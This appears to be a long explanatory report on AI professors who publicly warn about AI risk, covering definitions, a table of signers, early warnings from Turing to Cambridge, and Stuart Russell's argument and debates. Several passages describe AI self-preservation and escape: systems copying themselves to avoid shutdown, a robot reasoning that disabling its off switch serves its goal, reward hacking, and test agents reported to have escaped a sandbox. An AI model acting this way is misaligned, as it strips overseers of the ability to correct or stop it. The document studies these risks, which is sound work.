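# AI Professors Who Publicly Warn About AI Risk

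## Which professors, and what endorsing AI risk means

Some professors of artificial intelligence (AI) publicly warn that future AI systems could escape human control, or even wipe out humanity. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Hinton and Bengio won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Alan Turing raised the same worry in 1951, when he wrote that thinking machines would probably take control at some stage.

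In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 100 of the first signers were professors of AI. Many other AI professors did not sign, and some think the danger is remote or the warnings are harmful. The most prominent of these critics is Yann LeCun of New York University, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

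"AI professors warn of extinction" is true, but it covers people who have done very different things. One may have agreed by email to a one-sentence statement, while another may have founded an organisation to stop AI development.

### Terms

AI faculty are current or retired professors, in any department, who mainly research AI or machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs improve by fitting themselves to data). The Center for AI Safety groups its signers under a broader heading, "AI Scientists", which also includes company researchers and chief executives such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The number of names under that heading is therefore not the number of professors who signed.

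Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. By this definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people could never again overrule AI systems, even if nobody died and everyone lived comfortably.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. It is one way an existential catastrophe could happen, but it could also be smaller in scale and temporary.

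Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Some researchers define it more broadly. Boston University's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, a 2026 profile of an MIT professor, describes the aim as systems that follow the goals and values of their users "and of society at large". The two definitions conflict when a user wants to do something vicious, since a model that helps a poisoner is aligned only in the narrow sense.

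In alignment research, a proxy objective is the measurable goal that engineers give a system in place of what people want. For example, engineers who want to satisfy a video site's viewers might have its software maximise minutes watched. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a machine serves a person whose preferences it must learn.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly all of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) defines it a little more strictly, as systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its signers want governments to prohibit these systems.

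A moratorium is an agreed or legally required halt to a kind of AI development. Proposals vary widely in length and scope. An open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months. Some campaigners now want a halt with no end date.

The last term is p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These estimates are widely shared but hard to compare, because people define doom differently, consider different periods and make different assumptions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. A month later Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50%, assuming someone builds superintelligence.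 These figures alone don't show which of them is more worried.

### Four kinds of risk

"AI risk" can mean any of four things, and asking who, if anyone, intends the harm helps to tell them apart.

Misuse means that a person uses AI to cause harm deliberately, such as a terrorist who has a model help design a virus or a criminal who has it write malware. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but the system fails at its task or carries it out in a damaging way. Social harm, such as lost jobs or a flood of propaganda, results from many people and firms using AI more or less as intended. In loss of control, the AI system pursues an aim that people would reject, and they cannot correct or stop it. Extinction is the worst outcome of loss of control.

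The University of Oxford (2024), announcing a joint paper by leading AI scientists, described how people might lose control of AI. AI systems could win people's trust, acquire resources, influence decision-makers, and copy themselves across servers around the world so that nobody could shut them down. They might then turn to cybercrime, manipulation or biological weapons. The same acts appear under misuse, but here no human would be directing them.

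These categories overlap. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment found a way onto the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI worked out what had happened only afterwards. This looks like an accident with some features of loss of control, but it doesn't meet the definition of loss of control above if OpenAI could still switch the agents off. Social harm can also gradually become an existential risk. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risks, which arrive as one abrupt event, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it fails.

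Extinction can also have more than one cause. An engineered plague is misuse, and it could in principle kill everyone. The 2023 statement specifies an outcome but leaves the cause open, so someone who fears terrorists and someone who fears rogue machines could both sign it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, divided the risks differently in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He put malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate risks, treated the threat to human existence as a matter for future systems, and asked governments to deal with both. The preamble to the 2025 statement on superintelligence lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction, any of which could be a signer's reason for signing.

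### Four degrees of endorsement

Signing a statement is the lightest form of endorsement. The names on the 2023 statement are genuine, since the Center for AI Safety confirmed each one by email or personal contact. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that includes no probability, date or policy. A signature is therefore good evidence that a professor takes the risk seriously, but we can infer little else from it.

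The 2025 statement commits its signers to more, because it demands that no one develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. It had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. Most of the signers can't be AI experts; the Future of Life Institute lists actors, politicians and business leaders among them, along with Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Signers can still interpret the text in their own way. In remarks quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, although the text uses the word "prohibition".

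Arguing in one's own name means giving reasons that other people can check and attack, for example in an essay, a lecture or a long interview. A paper with many authors falls between signing and arguing, because readers can't tell how strongly each author held each view. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the 2024 joint paper, Russell made his own view clear by commenting in favour of strict government regulation over voluntary codes.

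Some professors go further and build a research programme on the concern. This is stronger evidence of conviction than a signature because it takes years of work and involves students' careers, but it is easy to read too much into it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, whose 2025 papers include one on assistance games and another on how companies' choices shape the abuse of deepfake video, a subject that has little to do with extinction. Likewise, *Our People*, the staff page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell directs at Berkeley, includes Emma Pierson, who works on inequality and healthcare, and Serina Chang, who works on public health. Their affiliation alone doesn't show that they believe AI poses an existential risk. Research belongs in this category only when the professor has also publicly tied it to the concern. Hadfield-Menell has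 at least signed the 2023 statement.

Campaigning here means doing more than signing a statement to press for a particular law or a halt to AI development. David Krueger, who taught at Cambridge until 2024, founded an organisation called Evitable in 2025 to seek an "immediate indefinite international moratorium" on AI development. Max Tegmark of MIT is president of the Future of Life Institute, which published both the March 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. Russell's centre helped to organise a September 2025 call for governments to agree on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that they would prohibit internationally. On a page of the campaign group ControlAI, Russell calls it "completely unacceptable" to proceed towards superintelligence with no concrete plan to control it. Hinton and Bengio are milder cases because neither runs a lobby group, but the table below counts them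 as campaigning because both joined Russell in 2024 in publicly backing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

Professors do not have to pass through these degrees in order. Hinton constantly argues about AI risk but has no research programme on it, while a younger professor may spend a whole career on alignment without ever writing an opinion piece.

### The people and their posts

The table lists 19 people. Its last column records the degrees of endorsement for which there is clear evidence, so someone marked only "signed" may well have said more elsewhere.

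| Person | Post | Department or unit | University | Title as of | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Distinguished professor | Electrical engineering and computer sciences | UC Berkeley | 2026 | Signed, argues, researches, campaigns |
| Dawn Song | Professor | Computer science | UC Berkeley | 2023 | Signed |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Assistant professor | Computer science | UC Berkeley | 2023 | Signed, researches |
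| Anca Dragan | Associate professor | Electrical engineering and computer sciences | UC Berkeley | 2026 (staff page partly old) | Signed, researches |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Associate professor | Electrical engineering and computer science | MIT | 2026 | Signed, researches |
| Max Tegmark | Professor | Physics | MIT | 2023 | Signed, argues, campaigns |
| David Krueger | Assistant professor | Computer science; Mila | Montréal | 2026 | Signed, argues, researches, campaigns |
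| Yoshua Bengio | Professor | Computer science; Mila | Montréal | Late 2024 or after | Signed, argues, researches, campaigns |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Professor emeritus | Computer science | Toronto | Late 2024 or after | Signed, argues, campaigns |
| David Duvenaud | Associate professor | Computer science | Toronto | 2023 | Signed, argues, researches |
| Roger Grosse | Associate professor; also Anthropic | Computer science | Toronto | 2023 | Signed, researches |
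| Andrew Yao | Dean | Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences; College of AI | Tsinghua | Late 2024 or after | Signed |
| Bart Selman | Professor | Computer science | Cornell | 2026 (staff page partly old) | Signed |
| Michael Wellman | Professor | Computer science and engineering | Michigan | 2026 (staff page partly old) | Signed |
| Michael Osborne | Professor of machine learning | Engineering science | Oxford | 2023 | Signed |
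| Philip Torr | Professor | Engineering science | Oxford | 2023 | Signed |
| Jeff Clune | Associate professor | Computer science | British Columbia | 2023 | Signed |
| Samuel Bowman | Associate professor; also Anthropic | Computer science | New York University | 2023 | Signed, researches |
| Scott Aaronson | Schlumberger Chair | Computer science | Texas at Austin | 2026 | Signed, argues |

Some of these academic titles may be out of date. Those marked 2023 come from the Center for AI Safety's list of signers. Hadfield-Menell signed as an assistant professor and has since moved up a rank, and Krueger signed when he was at Cambridge. Steinhardt and others may also have been promoted or moved. Russell's title is among the best supported. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Stuart Russell* gives it in full, and The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* identified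 him as a Berkeley professor in October 2026. The Center for Human-Compatible AI listed Dragan, Selman and Wellman on its staff page in September 2026, but that page still described a psychologist as about to move to Princeton in July 2018, so other entries may be old too. The entries for Hinton, Bengio and Yao come from the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between scientists from China and elsewhere. That list is undated, but it mentions Hinton's Nobel Prize, so it is from after October 2024.

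Bengio founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and now advises it. He also works at LawZero, a non-profit for research on safer AI. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported LawZero's 2025 launch.

### Borderline cases

Tegmark trained as a physicist and holds a physics chair. This report includes Tegmark because machine learning is now part of Tegmark's research, but a stricter reader could exclude Tegmark. Tegmark also heads the institute that published the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, so Tegmark's signature on either adds almost no independent evidence. A similar caution applies to Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement.

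Yao and Aaronson are highly regarded computer scientists who work mainly on the theory of computation, for which Yao won a Turing Award. Although Yao now runs a college of AI, neither is clearly AI faculty under the definition above, and their support is better read as the view of well-informed researchers in a neighbouring field.

Hinton's case is simpler. An emeritus professor has retired from the post and keeps the title, and the definition includes the retired.

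Company jobs are harder to weigh. Grosse and Bowman listed Anthropic alongside their universities when they signed in 2023, Duvenaud has led a safety team there, and Dragan has led safety work at Google DeepMind. Other signers also held posts at both a university and a company, including David Silver (University College London and Google DeepMind) and Elad Hazan (Princeton and Google DeepMind). Professors in this position can see models that outsiders can't. They also have a financial interest, but it is not obvious whether that gives them a reason to warn about extinction or to stay quiet, since such warnings can make a company look responsible but can also lead to regulation that costs it money.

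Cambridge comes up often, and its best-known institution in this area is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which a philosopher, an astronomer and a software entrepreneur founded in 2012, outside the university's AI departments. A link to the centre is weak evidence that a professor is alarmed about AI. Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, has served on its advisory board but said in 2018 that it was premature to be alarmed about machines seizing control, because AGI still depended on several conceptual advances. The 2023 signers from Cambridge's AI faculty included Krueger and Samuel Albanie, then an assistant professor of engineering. Krueger left for Montréal the following year, and nobody in the table now has a Cambridge post.

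## Early warnings from MIT and Cambridge, 1951 to 2013

The idea that machines might take over is older than the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy and three colleagues coined in 1955. The novelist Samuel Butler explored it in *Erewhon* in 1872. For about sixty years after Turing raised it, few academics took it seriously. Those who did worked mostly alone and tended to be mathematicians or philosophers.

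Alan Turing had trained at Cambridge and was working at the University of Manchester when he wrote *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), which he delivered on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He spent most of the lecture arguing that a machine could think and learn from experience, and discussed the consequences only at the end. He said thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing didn't explain how this would happen or suggest what to do about it.

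### The purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, a professor of mathematics at MIT, addressed much of what Turing had left out. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by rejecting as false and dangerous the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

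His counterexample was a program that played draughts (checkers). A simple draughts program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights would have best matched the wins, and uses them from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat the person who wrote it. The programmer had chosen the factors and the method of learning but could not foresee how it would play.

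Wiener then argued that people need to know when to switch a machine off, as well as be able to do it. He compared the operators to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no sense of the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. If a machine works faster than people can follow, they may learn too late that they should have stopped it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

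The factory also illustrates his other point, that a machine pursues the goal it has been given, however badly that goal matches what people want. Wiener compared this to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", where a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He argued that if people can't interfere once a machine has started, they need to check beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Stuart Russell took up this point half a century later.

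The danger arises when a machine has a badly chosen purpose and acts too fast for people to notice in time. People can tolerate either problem alone. Wiener's gravest example, a machine trained for nuclear war, combined the two. Engineers can't train a machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the game's scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient, and thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible.

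Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known learning program for draughts, published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

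This is a fair reply to the comparison with slaves, who have minds of their own. It is a weaker reply to the bottle factory example, because the factory has no will either and still ruins its owner by doing what he asked. Wiener's problem arguably begins with the subsidiary intentions, since someone who specifies a goal may not foresee the steps a learning program will take towards it.

Samuel held his position for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) described an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. Events up to 1981 had not contradicted him. But he noted that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because Wiener believed computers would stay far below the brain in complexity, and he accepted that microchips had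 since narrowed that gap.

### The intelligence explosion

Unlike either man, I. J. Good discussed what would happen if machines began to design machines. He was a Cambridge-trained statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war. His best-known paper on the subject appeared in 1965, when he held research posts in Oxford, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

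Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), contains a rougher version. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton for a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also rejected the saying that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, because some programs had already found better proofs than their programmers would have thought of.

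Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
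5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs the reasoning needed to get from the third step to the fourth. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design something better than the best machine people can build. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

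Chalmers also recognized that the argument could fail because returns might diminish. An explosion requires each gain in intelligence to bring a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If the first redesign makes a machine 10% more capable and each later gain is half the one before, the machine keeps improving, but its total improvement levels off at a little over 20%. In 1962, Good had thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he had no proof.

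In 1965, Good saw promise as well as danger in ultraintelligent machines. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and it gives the problem of control a single clause. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, he had said that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He became much gloomier with age. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

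His forecasts were poor. Besides the guess of 1978, he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge quoted that prediction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay republished by The Decoder. The argument is conditional, so the missed dates don't refute it, but they suggest he had little idea how hard the lizard would be.

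### What people should not delegate

Good was happy for "properly 'motivated'" machines to offer political and economic advice. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought some such uses would be wrong however well the machines worked. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that some users treated it as a sympathetic companion.

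In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is calculation, which people can program, while choosing depends on judgment, which draws on emotion and other things that can't be put into mathematics. Weizenbaum argued that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom, so people should never let them make important decisions. He accepted that AI might be possible. Accordingly, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, by the Stanford computer scientist Buchanan (1976), described the book as being about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do.

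Weizenbaum, who is sometimes grouped with Wiener as an early critic of AI at MIT, had an objection that would stand even if every machine were obedient and easy to switch off. Suppose a court used a program to sentence criminals, and it reached the same sentences as a good judge. Weizenbaum would have found this abhorrent, though Wiener's argument gives no reason to object to it. Weizenbaum's work therefore belongs in a history of AI ethics, but it is weak evidence that AI faculty in the 1970s feared losing control of machines.

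### The panel of 2008 to 2009

The first large group of AI faculty to examine the question together mostly rejected the worry. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs. Most were professors, including Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State and David Parkes of Harvard (IJCAI, 2009). Andrew Ng and Michael Wellman were also members, but Russell, Hinton and Bengio were not.

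The panel's terms of reference cited Good's intelligence explosion. Members were to review concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and consider whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain what autonomous systems do. They discussed these questions by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

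*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The chairs suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and drawing attention back to nearer problems, such as privacy, legal liability and malicious software that could learn. Members still agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was.

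This is good evidence that leading AI researchers were not alarmed in 2009, but the chairs reported no vote or probabilities and gave very little of the reasoning behind the scepticism. They attributed fears of losing control to lay people, futurists and novelists, and mentioned neither Turing nor Wiener. A panel is also no substitute for a survey, and the first modern expert poll began only in 2012.

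The chairs said that AI researchers found progress in their field somewhat disappointing, which may explain much of the panel's lack of alarm. Selman recalled in later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had seen no great urgency, and that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. About five years after the panel, he wrote, many AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. Selman and Wellman both later signed the 2023 extinction statement. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the project of that name, a planned century of regular reviews of AI's effects, back to the panel.

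### A centre at Cambridge

Meanwhile, three men from outside the field started a project at Cambridge to study AI and other catastrophic risks. In the summer of 2011, the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he already knew the astronomer Martin Rees, who had written about catastrophic risks from technology. The three announced their project in 2012, and it became the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

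In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), Price set out his own reasons while disclaiming any great expertise on AI. He argued that human intelligence, which allows people to dominate their environment, is the product of tight biological constraints, such as the need for a brain to fit through the birth canal. Machines don't share these constraints and may eventually do better, and he saw no compelling reason to be confident that humanity would come through such a change in reasonable shape. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, he compared people's position to that of gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their environment, not because humans hate them. Price's argument supports studying the risk but doesn't establish that the risk is large, and he thought the estimate Tallinn gave in the taxi was too pessimistic.

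Dechter (2013), an AI researcher, responded to Price's article within days in *Is AI scary?* and was "not remotely worried", citing months of struggling to build an AI algorithm.

None of the centre's founders was AI faculty. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) names the first advisers, who included philosophers, a statistician, a geneticist, a lawyer and the physicist Max Tegmark, and none of them was AI faculty either. This fits Selman's memory that the warnings came from outside the field. It also means the centre's founding was not an endorsement by Cambridge's AI professors.

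The absence of AI professors doesn't show that they had examined the worry and rejected it. The AAAI panel is much better evidence of that. The centre grew out of a chance conversation and was meant to cover biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change as well as AI. AI faculty also became involved soon afterwards. *Centre for Study of Existential Risk* reproduces an early list of advisers that includes Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, and Russell had joined the advisory board by February 2014, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014).

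## Stuart Russell and the Berkeley argument about fixed objectives, 2014 to 2026

Before 2014, most people who warned AI researchers about losing control of machines worked in other fields. Stuart Russell was harder to dismiss as an outsider, since many AI researchers had learned the subject from the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). The book teaches students to build machines that achieve whatever objective people give them, which Russell came to think is the wrong kind of machine to build.

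### From the textbook to *Human Compatible*

The first edition of the textbook closed with a section called "What if we do succeed?", which left the question open. Russell took it up in public in April 2014, when he wrote a short article for the Huffington Post with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The film *Transcendence* had just come out, and the four warned readers against dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, but they said little about why the machines would be dangerous.

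In a comment for the website Edge that November, Russell argued that the danger comes from machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of an objective that omits something people care about, whether or not the machines are conscious or hostile. He also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust experts who call something impossible, but it isn't evidence that AI researchers were making the same mistake.

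In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which promotes "provably beneficial" AI (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Its first investigators included Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley, as well as Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, who had served on the 2009 AAAI panel. Russell published his book *Human Compatible* in October 2019. A version of one chapter appeared as a magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which contains his argument and his replies to colleagues.

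### The argument

Russell starts from what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. For example, a route planner minimises travel time, and a chess program maximises its chance of winning.

His next premise is that people can't write down everything they care about, so the objective will be incomplete. Norbert Wiener raised this worry in 1960, and Russell's textbook illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner. If engineers reward the robot for each bit of dirt it cleans up, its best plan is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Russell's favourite real example is social media, where algorithms that maximised clicks learned to manipulate people's preferences.

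Leaving something out of a machine's objective does more harm as the machine becomes more capable. Suppose a machine divides 10 units of a resource between x, which its objective counts, and y, which the designer forgot. People need both, and the value to them is x times y. An even split gives them a value of 25. A weak machine that can shift only one unit from y to x reduces this to 24, and nobody notices. A powerful machine shifts everything to x, which reduces the value to zero. Russell argued more generally in his Edge comment that an optimiser will often push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values.

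The remaining premise is that a capable machine has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose success is worth 1 and a person will switch the robot off on the way with probability p. The robot's expected value is 1 − p if it leaves its switch alone, and 1 if it can disable the switch with no downside. Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan for any p above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money or computing power, which help with almost any objective.

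Together, these premises describe a machine that pursues the wrong objective and acts to stop people from correcting it. Russell concludes that the standard model is "simply bad engineering" and that researchers should replace it.

The premise about incomplete objectives seems to me the strongest, since even his critics mostly accept it. The shutdown premise is sound for a machine that plans ahead, understands that it has an off switch and can easily disable it. The first premise is more open to doubt, because it described most AI research in 2014 but less clearly describes a language model. The argument does not establish when such machines will arrive.

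### Ng, Brooks and other early critics

Andrew Ng, by then a vice-president of the Chinese company Baidu, made the best-known dismissal. Scientific American quoted him as saying that worrying about killer machines was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", where nobody had yet set foot. Russell replied that when to start work on a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on how far off the problem is. If astronomers found in 2019 that an asteroid would hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought the analogy was wrong, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

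Ng's remark is really a claim about timing, and it has aged badly.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and longtime MIT professor, objected that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people set it without also understanding the problems it was causing them. Russell accepted that the machine might fully understand those problems. But if its objective leaves them out, they don't affect which plan it prefers, just as a self-driving car doesn't start refusing certain addresses when it becomes a better driver.

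I think Russell has the stronger argument. Brooks's argument works only if a machine's understanding of what people want changes the machine's objective, and he gave no mechanism for that. Developers might well find one by training a system to act on its understanding of people's wishes, but they would then have abandoned the standard model, as Russell asks them to.

A 2016 report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence said that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Russell found it odd for a field to defend itself by predicting its own failure, and pointed out that the report gave no evidence. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, accused Hawking and Elon Musk of Luddism. Russell answered that nobody calls a nuclear engineer a Luddite for wanting to control the fission reaction.

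### The 2019 exchange with LeCun and Zador

The most revealing argument took place online and began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article of 26 September 2019 by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two evolved together in primates. They gave the example of orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary, and whose females don't seek dominance. They added that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

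Russell replied in the comments under LeCun's post about the article. He restated his coffee robot example as a small formal decision problem in which the robot can press a button that switches off the human. If there is any chance that the human will interfere, the best solution includes pressing the button. He called this "a simple mathematical observation" and said that the absence of built-in instincts was irrelevant.

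LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards. He argued that the robot would have no reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers could include safeguards in the objective and add more when something went wrong. He also said that machines are physically vulnerable, and that a second machine built only to stop a rogue one would win, given similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists. He compared Russell's worry to warning that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to build such cars.

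Zador objected to the example itself, arguing that killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan because people retaliate, which makes it risky. He compared such a plan to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not the natural answer.

Russell's best reply to LeCun used the example of Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion too. Russell said this supported his argument, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and had found out only after the damage began. LeCun found this unremarkable because, in his view, people always correct incentives when side effects appear. Russell also compared fossil fuel companies to machines that pursue profit, and said they had outmanoeuvred the people trying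 to correct them.

By the end of the debate, LeCun had conceded Russell's second premise, that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective. He still disagreed with Russell about whether people would notice the errors in time and be able to fix them. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's survival.

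The coffee example leaves out what the robot could lose by disabling its switch, as Zador's objection shows. If that loss is c, disabling the switch is worthwhile only when p is greater than c. Against armed and suspicious humans, c may be large. But it will presumably fall as machines become more capable, and a robot could disable its switch quietly without attacking anyone. LeCun's other point, that AI systems in 2019 were trained in advance and then ran without pursuing any objective on their own, was fair at the time. It is much weaker now that companies deploy AI agents, and the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in 2026 found a route their designers hadn't foreseen.

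### Assistance games

Russell's alternative is to build machines that don't know exactly what their objective is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates his three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

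*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) put the argument in mathematical form. Russell wrote it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a student at Berkeley, Dragan and a fourth author. Researchers now usually call its model an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ (theta) that stands for the person's preferences. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value and updates those probabilities as it watches what the person does. At each step both players choose an action, which determines their reward and how the world changes. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

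The older technique of inverse reinforcement learning also infers people's preferences from their behaviour, but it has two flaws for this purpose. First, the robot can adopt those preferences as its own, so that after watching someone make coffee every morning, it wants coffee itself. The shared reward avoids this because the robot's aim is to satisfy the person. Second, the technique assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, which is often a poor way to teach.

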